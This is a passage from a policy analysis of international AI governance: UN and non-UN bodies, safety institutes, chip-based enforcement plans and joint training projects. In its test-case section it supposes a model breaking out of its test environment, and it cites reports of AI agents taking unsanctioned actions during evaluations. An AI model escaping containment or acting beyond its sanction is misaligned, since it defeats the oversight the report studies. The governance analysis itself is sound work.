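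WAICO has few protections against capture. It can accept money from companies and individuals if the council approves, but the agreement doesn't limit what one donor may give or require a public register of donations. WAICO intends to help align technical standards, yet it has no permanent scientific body to challenge the secretariat. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. WAICO seems better suited to training officials and sharing technology than to supervising developers. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed that it create a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

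Countries that join one group may soon lose their place in another. In June 2026, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that works to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and in July it signed the WAICO agreement. According to Sytnik, Washington then drafted a warning that it could exclude countries that joined both. Such a rule would limit forum shopping by making states choose between the groups.

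The United States and China also have a direct link. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

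This arrangement includes the two states that matter most and needs no treaty, so it could work faster than anything at the UN. However, Bessent described warnings and exchanges but did not mention inspections. Without inspections, each government would have to choose to disclose that one of its own companies had lost control of an AI system. Other countries would depend on these two governments to pass on the information.

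| Function | Inside the UN | Outside the UN |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
| Standard-setting | ITU, for technical standards | OECD and G7 (voluntary); Council of Europe (binding, but general); WAICO (planned) |
| Licensing | Nobody | Some national governments |
| Inspection and testing | Nobody | National institutes, mostly by agreement with companies; the EU's AI Office |
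| Judging breaches | Nobody | National regulators; the AI Office |
| Enforcement | Security Council, subject to the veto | National governments; the EU, in its own market |
| Joint research | Nobody on a large scale | The institutes' network, on testing methods; WAICO (planned) |
| Sharing of access | ITU and other agencies | WAICO (planned) |

Scientific assessment is the only function with fully working bodies both inside and outside the UN, so it is the best example of how a division of labour has turned out.

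### Two reports on the science

In November 2023, the British government, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, with a second edition a year later. By mid-2024, the UN seemed likely to create a panel of its own. That July, the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how the two efforts should fit together.

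Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, drew on that workshop to argue that no single process could do all the work of assessing AI's risks. A report on all of AI's risks and benefits would interest more governments but take longer and give them more to argue about. Scientists working without governments could be quick and frank, but governments might ignore them. Peer-reviewed research is reliable, but the newest information about frontier models is often unpublished and belongs to companies.

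Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, much as they are in the IPCC, the climate panel. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The whole process takes five to seven years, but the negotiation commits governments to the findings and introduces the officials who will later have to act on them to one another. A separate body, led by independent scientists, would publish a narrow report on advanced AI every year. Its host could be the network of safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council. The two bodies could share advisers and observe each other's meetings, but close ties might slow the narrow report down.

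They also warned against a UN report written by scientists alone, because it might water down the treatment of serious risks to suit a wide audience and still fail to win governments' commitment. The UN created something fairly close to the kind of report they warned against.

| | Broad report, as proposed | UN Panel | Narrow report, as proposed | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
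| Scope | Risks and benefits of AI | Seven areas, from AI science to child safety | Risks of advanced AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Authors | Scientists, with governments | 40 experts | Independent scientists | Independent experts |
| Governments' role | Shape the report and approve its summary | Appoint the members | Limited | Nominate advisers; the chair has the last word |
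| Frequency | Every few years | Every year | Every year | About every year |
| Host | UN | UN | Institutes' network, OECD or International Science Council | British government |

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The 120 days between them were four more than the test run took and a small fraction of an IPCC cycle. The Panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can do was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling these agents lagged behind. It also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. The co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

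The Panel does not seem to have played down the risks. In a statement accompanying the report, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Pouget and colleagues' other concern, about governments' commitment, seems more justified. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States still sent a White House adviser to speak at the Geneva dialogue, and the adviser talked about adoption and economic growth.

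Closer government involvement probably would not have kept the United States' support. In January 2026, the American government announced that it would leave the IPCC, the model that Pouget and colleagues recommended. Time reported that the United States had also declined to back the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which was produced outside the UN. The American vote on the Panel is better evidence of the government's general attitude to international bodies than of a flaw in the Panel's design.

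Bengio chairs one of the two reports and co-chairs the other, which should make it easier to avoid contradictions and share information without a formal agreement. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the reports had converged on the same issues, including biosecurity and disruption to jobs. But this agreement is less reassuring because the reports share a leader and rely on much of the same research.

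Others doubt the Panel's independence from the industry. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one outlet's investigation, and it suggests a way the Panel could be influenced but does not show that any of the Panel's findings were biased.

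Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, comes closest to identifying one. He argues that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, and that governments may copy this definition into their policies. The wording suits developers, but Salvaggio traces the same drift through definitions written between 2019 and 2026, including those of the OECD and the EU, so it may just be how committees tend to write. He also quotes a passage in which the Panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

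In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, says any such panel has to balance governments' need for assessments that take account of politics with scientists' need to be free of politics to be credible. The Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* both prioritize speed and scientific freedom. No body is yet doing the slow work of getting governments to agree on what the evidence shows.

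### Institutes that test but cannot act

An international testing body would probably recruit from the national institutes and use their methods, so the institutes' domestic powers are a useful guide to what it could do. The best survey is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper from August 2026. It covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Taiwan. None of the 20 is home to a company that trains frontier models.

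Five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills in June and July 2026. They looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents, and also recorded 205 cases where a full search found nothing. An AI model helped extract most of the provisions, but a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

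Eleven of the twenty have an AI safety institute or an equivalent body, but none of these bodies has a duty to monitor breaches of prohibitions. Only one of them, the EU's AI Office, can act on what an evaluation finds. The British institute, one of the most experienced, tests models that companies choose to submit and can't order a company to change them.

There is also little binding law on testing. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, only six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require developers to evaluate their own models. Ninety of the 136 involve self-assessment. The researchers also counted 127 prohibitions, of which 56% do not specify who should detect breaches. By their percentages, only about eight assign monitoring to a body other than the regulated organisation, always one with another main job, such as a police force or a procurement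 ministry.

The sample leaves out the United States and China, where the frontier developers are, and the researchers did not choose it to be representative. They also read the rules but did not observe what officials do. An expert told them that companies in Japan take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so a country with no binding AI law can still put real pressure on companies. The count of zero is fairly reliable for written duties, but it doesn't prove that nobody is watching in practice.

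Keeping testing separate from punishment has advantages. A company may show more to testers who can't fine it, and lobbyists have less reason to pressure an institute that can't block a product. IAEA inspectors can't impose sanctions either, but they have to report non-compliance, and most AI institutes have no such duty. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority.

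Instead of giving the institutes power to punish, a law could keep them as testers but require them to report certain results to a regulator, which would have to respond by a deadline. Someone would first have to define a bad result. Most of the documents that require safety tests do not say what counts as passing, and none of the 127 prohibitions sets a level of capability at which it takes effect. The researchers point out that governments could fill many of these gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement.

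### The test case under present arrangements

Suppose state A is the United States, with the company based in California, state B is the United Arab Emirates, and state C is Germany. The run would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 10^25 / (10^5 × 10^15) = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. It would pass 10^26, the figure in Californian and South Korean law, in less than 12 days. These thresholds only determine which duties the company has, and none of them stops the training.

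| Question | Who decides | Result for the test run |
|---|---|---|
| May the training start? | The company, unless A or B intervenes | No international approval |
| Who inspects? | Nobody has to | The American institute may test the model by agreement |
| May the company use the model internally? | The company | It has to report some risks to California |
| May it release the model? | The company in A; the AI Office can restrict sales in C | No approval in advance |
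| Who can order a stop? | A or B, for the training; the AI Office, for EU sales | No international body can |
| Who hears appeals? | National and EU courts | The company can appeal |

California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. They must also give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so California's law is one of the few that cover a model before it goes on sale. A federal executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

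The American government can still block a model's release in practice. Tanner and colleagues also mention that it held up the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, which led several US partners to ask for assurances of continued access to American models. State C could therefore lose access to a model because of a decision A made without it, or receive a dangerous one because A did nothing.

According to the twenty-jurisdiction study, the UAE has no binding national rule on training a general-purpose model. The binding provisions the study found there come from data protection rules in a Dubai financial zone. B could still cut off the electricity or use its general powers over companies, but it would need a reason to give up an expensive data centre.

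The strictest rules are in C, because EU law applies in Germany. A company that wants to sell the model there has to test it, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office can demand information, run its own evaluations, require the company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. The company can argue that its model is an exception despite the computation used, and can challenge the Office's decisions in EU courts.

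Much of this protection depends on which country C is. In South Korea, the threshold is ten times as high, and the law's special category applies only if the model also meets tests of how advanced and how risky it is. In Japan, guidance and the conditions of government contracts would apply to the company. In South Africa, the researchers found no rules on general-purpose AI.

Suppose that on day 20 the partly trained model breaks out of its test environment, and the company contains it before it does any harm. This is realistic, since in July 2026 the British institute reported 19 cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action across ten of its evaluation runs. Yet none of the twenty jurisdictions requires companies to report a near miss, and Gomez and colleagues, whom the study cites, found the same gap in California's law.

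If the company did tell the US government, American officials could warn China through the new channel, while the Emirati and German governments might not be told. The UN Panel could discuss the case in its next annual report. Meanwhile, the training could continue to day 116. If the company then kept the model for its own research, the AI Office would probably have no grounds to intervene, because the EU's rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the market.

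## Plans that give inspection, chip controls and training to different bodies

Under the arrangements of late 2026, no international body could delay or stop the test run. Two detailed plans, each with four parts, would change this. In 2023, Ho and colleagues started with the tasks that might need international bodies and sorted them into groups. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, started with chips in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he wrote in 2024 and posted in 2025. Under his plan, countries could buy advanced chips only if they regulated frontier AI properly. Ho and colleagues describe in more detail what the bodies would do, while Belfield better explains why governments would obey them.

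### Four bodies grouped by function

Ho and colleagues put functions together when they support one another and an existing organisation already combines them.

| Body | Functions | Precedents | The plan's own doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Builds expert agreement on opportunities and risks | IPCC | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Sets standards, helps governments apply them, possibly monitors compliance | ICAO, IAEA, FATF | Slow standards; weak reasons to join; unclear scope |
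| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buys or develops frontier AI and widens access to it | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spread of dangerous technology; poor countries lack more than access |
| AI Safety Project | Carries out technical safety research | CERN, the ITER fusion project | Limited access to companies' models; loss of safety researchers at companies |

Monitoring is optional because the need for it depends on the problem. Common standards help governments that want safe AI but don't know what to require. Monitoring helps most when governments have reasons to undercut one another and each needs proof that the others are keeping their commitments. It could range from self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement, to inspections of large data centres. Governments will find more intrusive monitoring harder to agree on.

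The UN Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* now do most of the work proposed for the Commission. Ho and colleagues worried that such a body would have too little research to summarise. By comparison, the latest IPCC climate assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. They also suspected that a panel chosen to represent the whole world might struggle to reach a consensus, and that smaller, less official panels could respond faster. Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's eleven authors, later led one body of each kind.

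The Collaborative's modest purpose would be to supply AI models to countries that companies serve badly, for example because a model handles their languages poorly or costs too much. Its more ambitious purpose would be to offer governments safe frontier models in return for stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Countries might also be less afraid of falling behind in a race if a neutral coalition had powerful AI of its own.

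Useful models can also be dangerous, so the Collaborative would spread the danger if it shared its models widely. But governments would have less reason to join if it kept them to itself. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admitting only those that accept the rules, though either approach would deny some countries the access the Collaborative is meant to widen.

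The Safety Project would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models. Companies might refuse access, because a visiting researcher could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. Some research avoids this problem. Researchers can develop tests through an ordinary connection to a model on the company's servers, and although studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, an older model is often enough. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how new models are made and influence the work. The suggested remedy is to let researchers hold posts at both. That would keep expertise in the companies, but the project would then include people paid by the companies whose products it studies.

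The paper does not claim this is the best grouping. It calls the Commission and the Safety Project an obvious pair, since a body that summarises research could also carry it out. However, the combined body would then assess its own findings.

It also leaves open which of the four should belong to the UN. Nabil's answer, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, depends on where the expertise is. A few countries and companies have most of the computing power, so he thinks like-minded, technologically advanced states would run a safety project better than the UN. He would have the UN work on technical standards, voluntary frameworks and advice for developing countries. He opposes a general AI agency because UN members disagree even on narrow questions. In October 2023, five countries voted against a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons and eight abstained. But this vote is weak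 evidence for his view, because the resolution passed easily.

The weakest part of the plan is the incentive to join. Ho and colleagues list possible incentives, including access to the Collaborative's models, access to computing power, and import restrictions like those in jurisdictional certification, but don't choose among them. Access to models works as an incentive only if the Collaborative has models worth having, which requires either huge sums of money or the companies' cooperation. Five of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which could become suppliers to two of the four bodies. That is a reason to look closely at how the supply contracts would work, though it doesn't discredit the paper, which also discusses inspections of data centres.

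### Belfield's plan, from national rules to a joint project

Belfield's plans rely on frontier training needing large, visible and expensive equipment. A regulator would have to watch only five to ten companies. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three firms, while each sensitive good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield concedes that his plans would make much less sense if more computation stopped producing better models, or if developers could spread a training run across many small sites.

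The plan has four parts, which would grow in stages.

| Part | First steps | Last steps |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Companies announce large training runs and share safety tests | Regulators approve runs in advance, inspect data centres and decide on release |
| International AI Agency | National institutes test new models and compare methods | Inspectors visit the largest data centres |
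| Secure Chips Agreement | Manufacturers number and register advanced chips | Exporters refuse large quantities to states outside the agency |
| US-led allied partnership | Governments agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips | Other frontier projects join; the partnership makes agreements with adversaries |

The parts depend on one another. The agency needs national rules to compare, and the chip agreement needs the agency to say which countries comply. Countries might also have to join the chip agreement before they could join the partnership. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades.

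The domestic rules would apply to training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that should rise over time so that the rules cover only a few models. He would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover these only after training, when someone may already have stolen the model. At first, a company would only have to notify the government of a planned run. Later, it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators prepare for nuclear power plants. The safety case would cover the abilities the company expects, its security and its plans for testing. Eventually, each run could require approval from regulators, as rocket launches do, and they could refuse if the company had not shown that the risks were low.

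The second decision comes before release. Independent testers would examine the model, and the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before approving it. Testing would also take place during the training run. Having both decisions is sensible because the first has to rely on forecasts, while the second can use evidence but may come too late to prevent theft of the model. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, the one that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

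Companies can avoid a fixed threshold, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review by a computer scientist at the University of Chester, describes a loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Belfield's outline partly closes this loophole, because smaller models skip the notification but still go through tests before release, and the large model would also need approval. The loophole is more serious if the company trains the large model in a country without such rules.

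Belfield expected the first steps to create pressure for further ones. In the United States, the first step was a duty to report large training runs, created by an executive order in October 2023. The next administration revoked that order in January 2025, as Ansari recounts.

Belfield is a little inconsistent about what the agency would monitor. His summary has it certify national regulations, while the main text has it check companies and data centres, and he calls this range a spectrum. A verdict on each country would be enough for the chip agreement, because exporters need to know only whether the country qualifies. But a certificate based on laws alone would depend on the national regulator, and the Boeing 737 MAX showed how badly such reliance can go wrong. Site inspections would be safer but would come late in his plan. He notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen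 years after the agency was founded.

### The allied partnership

The last part would make frontier training a joint project of the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies. Belfield reasons that by 2030 a frontier training run might need 2 × 10^29 FLOP, tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity. That investment could be too large for almost any company and a strain even for most governments.

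He compares the partnership with a purely private project and a purely national one on seven properties. The partnership comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, low risk of misuse and not provoking rivals. It comes second to a national project on security, because more partners mean more potential spies, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his judgement, and they depend on how much the partners can restrain the United States.

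The other countries could probably restrain the United States only a little. Belfield considers consensus, majority voting and votes weighted by funding, but thinks all three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult the others. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by its security services. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs and got access according to their contributions, while the United States kept the best terms. He admits that the programme is also a warning, because it became notorious for delays and overspending.

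Allies would have some leverage because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. In theory, they could take their contributions to a rival project, but East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence, so Belfield doubts they would. The allies' main protection would be the right to object and, if necessary, to leave.

No law would force private developers to join the project. Chip makers would sell the newest chips to it first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Licensed firms in the partner countries would then get the older chips, and could also run the project's models. Having fewer rivals might reduce the pressure to cut corners, but Belfield acknowledges that going from about four frontier projects to one would concentrate power further. The partnership would also make the largest chip-producing state the leading developer,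 and so the party with the most to lose from strict inspection.

### Chip access as an incentive

Access to chips is a good incentive because countries need a steady supply of them. Belfield argues that nobody can stockpile chips for long, since each generation is soon out of date. A government that lost access would fall behind, and it could regain access by complying again.

Cutting off a state's chip supply takes effect slowly. Suppose exporters cut off state B just after the test run of 10^27 FLOP. According to Ansari, the computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued for two years, a frontier run would need 16 times as much computation and take 116 × 16 = 1,856 days, or about five years, on B's 100,000 old chips, which is too long for B to compete at the frontier.

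But developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If better methods cut the computation needed to a third in those two years, B could train a model as capable as the original one in 39 days. Chip controls can therefore keep a country from training the newest models much more reliably than they can keep it from developing a dangerous ability that older chips are already enough to produce.

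The same dependence on chips could let the countries that supply them override the agency. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. They could refuse chips to a certified country that they distrusted, or sell to a friendly country that had failed its inspection, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India. They could do either without influencing the inspectors. A country that expected this would pay more attention to the exporters than to the agency.

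American policy suggests that the exporters would want to keep this freedom. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an American rule that sorted countries into three groups. Close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, would have got no chips, and most others would have fallen in between. In May 2025, the new administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect and replace it with a simpler one. That July, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the government to keep building data centres with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in computing power. A certificate of safe regulation would satisfy only part of that concern, because the Emirates could follow every safety rule and still have more chips than Washington wanted.

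Belfield accepts that critics could call the agreement an unfair hierarchy, as they have called the NPT, and that Gulf states might resent it. His main reply is that chip controls already exist and will probably continue. Excluded countries now have no reliable way to get chips, but his agreement would offer them chips if they prove they comply. He also argues that exporters would share an interest in denying chips to "compute havens", countries that attract developers with lax rules, because these havens would undercut the exporters' own regulations.

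This reply works for countries like the Emirates, if the exporters keep their promises, but it is much weaker for China, the main target of the controls. Belfield thinks the agency would most likely consist of American allies without China, because of rivalry and fears of espionage. China would then have little chance of earning a certificate, however it regulated AI. His answer on legitimacy is similarly limited, because several elected governments would give a joint project more legitimacy than one government or company could, but mostly among their own citizens.

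The treaty could reduce the problem by requiring exporters to sell to any certified country, or at least to give reasons for a refusal that an arbitrator could review. It could also subject the exporters' own data centres to the same inspections. These duties would give the agency's decisions some independent force, but the exporters would lose much of the power that makes the arrangement attractive to them, so they might refuse. Without such duties, even an honest and competent agency could serve the exporters' interests, because they would choose which of its findings to act on.

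### Two other ways to divide the work

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe also wants the chip-producing states to use their lead. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modelled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN. The podcast *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024) discusses the plan as regulation of AI supply chains by the United States and its allies to promote safe development. Eisenhower's proposal grew into the IAEA, which almost every country has joined and whose board often includes America's rivals. In O'Keefe's plan, by contrast, the power to regulate starts with the United States and its allies, so other countries have to trust that group's intentions.

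In 2023, Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement with three parts, set out in Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023). The UN would convene a scientific panel like the IPCC. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the body that watches for threats to the financial system, would help national authorities respond to crises caused by AI. The United States, China and their largest technology companies would run a regime like arms control, monitoring chips and data centres to keep dangerous systems from spreading.

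| Plan | For all countries | For a smaller group | Who controls the step that gives the plan force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Scientific assessment; standards, in the long run | Urgent standards and safety research, at first | Undecided: whoever holds the models, chips or markets |
| Belfield | Possibly the agency, in the long run | Inspection, chip controls and frontier training | Chip-producing states, above all the United States |
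| O'Keefe | Safer AI, as a result of the club's rules | Regulation of the supply chain | The United States and its allies |
| Eurasia Group | Scientific assessment | Control of chips and dangerous systems; probably crisis response | The United States and China, with their companies |

Scientific assessment is the easiest function to open to every country, because a country loses little by letting others read the same report. The plans differ most over China. Belfield and O'Keefe would use an advantage over it, while Bremmer and Suleyman would make it one of the two main guarantors, alongside the United States. If both powers had to agree, neither could easily use the controls against the other, but together they could still use them against everyone else, and a disagreement could stop the system from working.

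The third plan, from Eurasia Group, is more exposed to industry capture because companies would be members and developers would help set up the monitoring of their own technology. The direct channel that the United States and China announced in 2026 is closer to this plan than to Belfield's, although neither government has promised inspections.

### Which hardware checks are ready

All plans that depend on chips need a way to find out where the chips are and what they are doing. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of doing this based on published research, choosing the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The ratings are one person's judgement, and classified work may be further ahead.

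| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, measurements of electricity use, site inspections, export controls |
| Near term | Identity checks on customers, chip registers, software that estimates a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Counters inside chips, proof of how a model was trained, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that several parties must unlock together, built-in limits on connections between chips |

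Methods usable now can reveal a good deal about a cooperative company. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested the software on users who disguise their work, and electricity use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Today's technology allows inspectors to visit a site but not to watch it continuously.

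Location checks are fairly close to being ready for use. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Brass and Aarne, whom Ansari cites, estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The method could show that chips had left state B, but not what B was doing with them.

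The checks that would matter most in a treaty between rivals are the least mature. Existing Nvidia H100 chips can prove some facts about a computation without revealing all of it, but this does not yet work across the thousands of chips that a frontier training run needs. Counters that stop a chip after a permitted number of operations exist only as designs. A study that Ansari cites estimates that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to install in enough data centres. If work began in 2026, they would be in place between about 2031 and 2034. Ansari thinks the chip producers' leverage might weaken by 2032 in a pessimistic case or last until 2036 in an optimistic one.

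The chips probably don't need perfect security. A government with a specialised laboratory could alter a few, but altering thousands one by one would be hugely expensive. Ansari therefore recommends designs that leave traces of tampering for inspectors to find. A hidden flaw added during manufacture is a larger danger, because it would affect every chip in a production run. Importing countries might reasonably suspect exporters of adding such flaws.

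The sovereignty problem is most severe with remote off-switches, because a foreign government could use them to shut down another country's data centres. Giving several governments a vote would help, but the voting rule matters. If chips need unanimous approval to keep running, any one government can shut them down, whereas requiring unanimity for a shutdown lets any one government protect an ally, as the veto does in the UN Security Council. Under majority rule, no single government could force or block a shutdown, but few chip-importing countries would be reassured if all the voters were chip producers.

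The ratings suggest that Belfield's early steps are realistic. Governments could introduce safety cases, registers and inspections with little new technology. They should not yet promise automatic enforcement, since the chips it requires do not exist.

### The test case under both plans

Suppose again that the company is American, the data centre is in the Emirates and the customers are in Germany. The table shows each plan as if it were fully in place, and includes Belfield's plan both before and after the partnership takes over frontier training.

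| Question | Ho and colleagues | Belfield, before the partnership | Belfield, with the partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| May B have the chips? | Exporting states decide | Only if the agency certifies B | The partnership gets the newest chips first |
| May the training start? | National regulators decide, using common standards | Regulators in A and B decide | The US government decides after consulting allies |
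| Who inspects? | National regulators, perhaps the Organisation | National regulators and the agency | The project's testers, perhaps with the agency |
| May the company release the model? | National regulators decide | National regulators decide after independent tests | The project decides who gets access |
| Who can order a stop? | A or B | A or B; exporters can withhold later chips | The US government |
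| Who hears appeals? | National courts | National courts | No forum specified |

Under the first plan, the result depends on what the Organisation can offer or withhold. If the Emirates valued the Collaborative's models, they might adopt the Organisation's standards and require tests before the training run. If not, the company could train much as it does now. Germany might get useful help with assessing the finished model, but only after the main decision had been made.

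Belfield's plan would change the result before the run began. He names the Emirates as a large importer that lacked effective regulation of frontier AI, so they would have to pass a law and let the agency check it before receiving 100,000 advanced chips. The company would then need approval, because the run is ten times his threshold. His national rules cover both training on a country's territory and training by its companies, so the United States and the Emirates could each claim the right to decide. He does not say whose decision would prevail. Requiring both approvals would be safest, but it would add delay and duplicate some work.

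If the Emirates turned inspectors away on day 20, they would lose their certificate. As under jurisdictional certification, this would stop new chip deliveries but not the training run. The full penalty would come only later, as their equipment aged. A remote off-switch could stop the run within days, if chips with one existed and the governments that controlled them agreed to use it.

Both plans are weak on companies' internal use of their own models. The Organisation could write standards for it, but they might go unenforced. Belfield's tests during training would warn regulators early, but his release gate covers deployment in general. This leaves unclear whether a company needs permission to use a model for its own research, which the national rules could settle in a sentence.

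With the partnership in place, the run would probably move to the United States, and the Emirates would lose the data centre's business and their power to refuse. If Germany were a partner, it could receive the model through a licensed firm. It could object or leave the project if it thought the training too dangerous, but leaving would end its access to the model and would not stop the run.

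## Joint training projects and the separation of developer from regulator

Governments could also pool their money and train frontier models themselves, as in Belfield's allied partnership. Some proposals would give such a joint project authority over everyone else's training too. The project would then have a conflict of interest, because it would have a stake in the success of its own models while judging whether they were safe and deciding whether anyone else could build competing ones. Nuclear power offers some evidence about this conflict, because a single US agency once both promoted reactors and regulated them.

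### One laboratory with an exclusive right to train

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most centralised design. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of the work people do. One international laboratory would have the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' computing jobs, would enforce the ban, and member states would check one another's enforcement.

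Hausenloy and colleagues argue that testing a finished model is too late, because a system could become dangerous during training. They conclude that somebody has to watch development constantly and be able to stop it, and that this requires a single facility. But inspectors could also watch several laboratories at once, so the argument supports close supervision better than a monopoly.

The laboratory would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones. It would move on to more capable models only if it succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for new research. It would apparently judge its own proofs. *Taking control* (2023), which backs the same plan, would give world leaders and AI experts a say in what is safe enough to develop.

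The United States and China could lead the project, and every other country could join. All members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries, but only selected researchers would see the most advanced work. The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and would have no connection to the internet. Researchers could go to prison for revealing secrets and would be barred from similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule or budget, and they set aside the question of whether governments would agree. They say an outside auditor could complement the laboratory.

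*International AI Institutions* describes Daniel Dewey's proposal for a joint project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development, in the spirit of the Baruch Plan. Dewey thought it might be politically intractable.

### A partnership without the two leading powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for a joint project that excludes the United States and China. Its members would be "AI bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some computing power but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. Without such a project, these countries could import models from suppliers that might cut them off, or they could limit their use of AI and fall behind.

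Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and could receive licensing rights in proportion to their contributions. Governments would oversee the project, but appointed managers would run it, so that decisions would not have to wait for a consensus. The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally for members or release them openly. The Blueprint sets no voting rule and says little about security, except that the project should avoid foreign-owned data centres where it can. It does not propose giving the project any power over other developers.

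It is uncertain whether the partnership could reach the frontier. According to figures in the Blueprint, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. If the 79,000 chips were as fast as those in the test case, they would need 147 days for the test run. The EU's plans for five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each would greatly increase the partnership's computing power, but most of those chips would be American, so the United States could still delay the project.

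The partnership's case on talent is weaker than it looks. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who left their home countries long ago and may not want to return.

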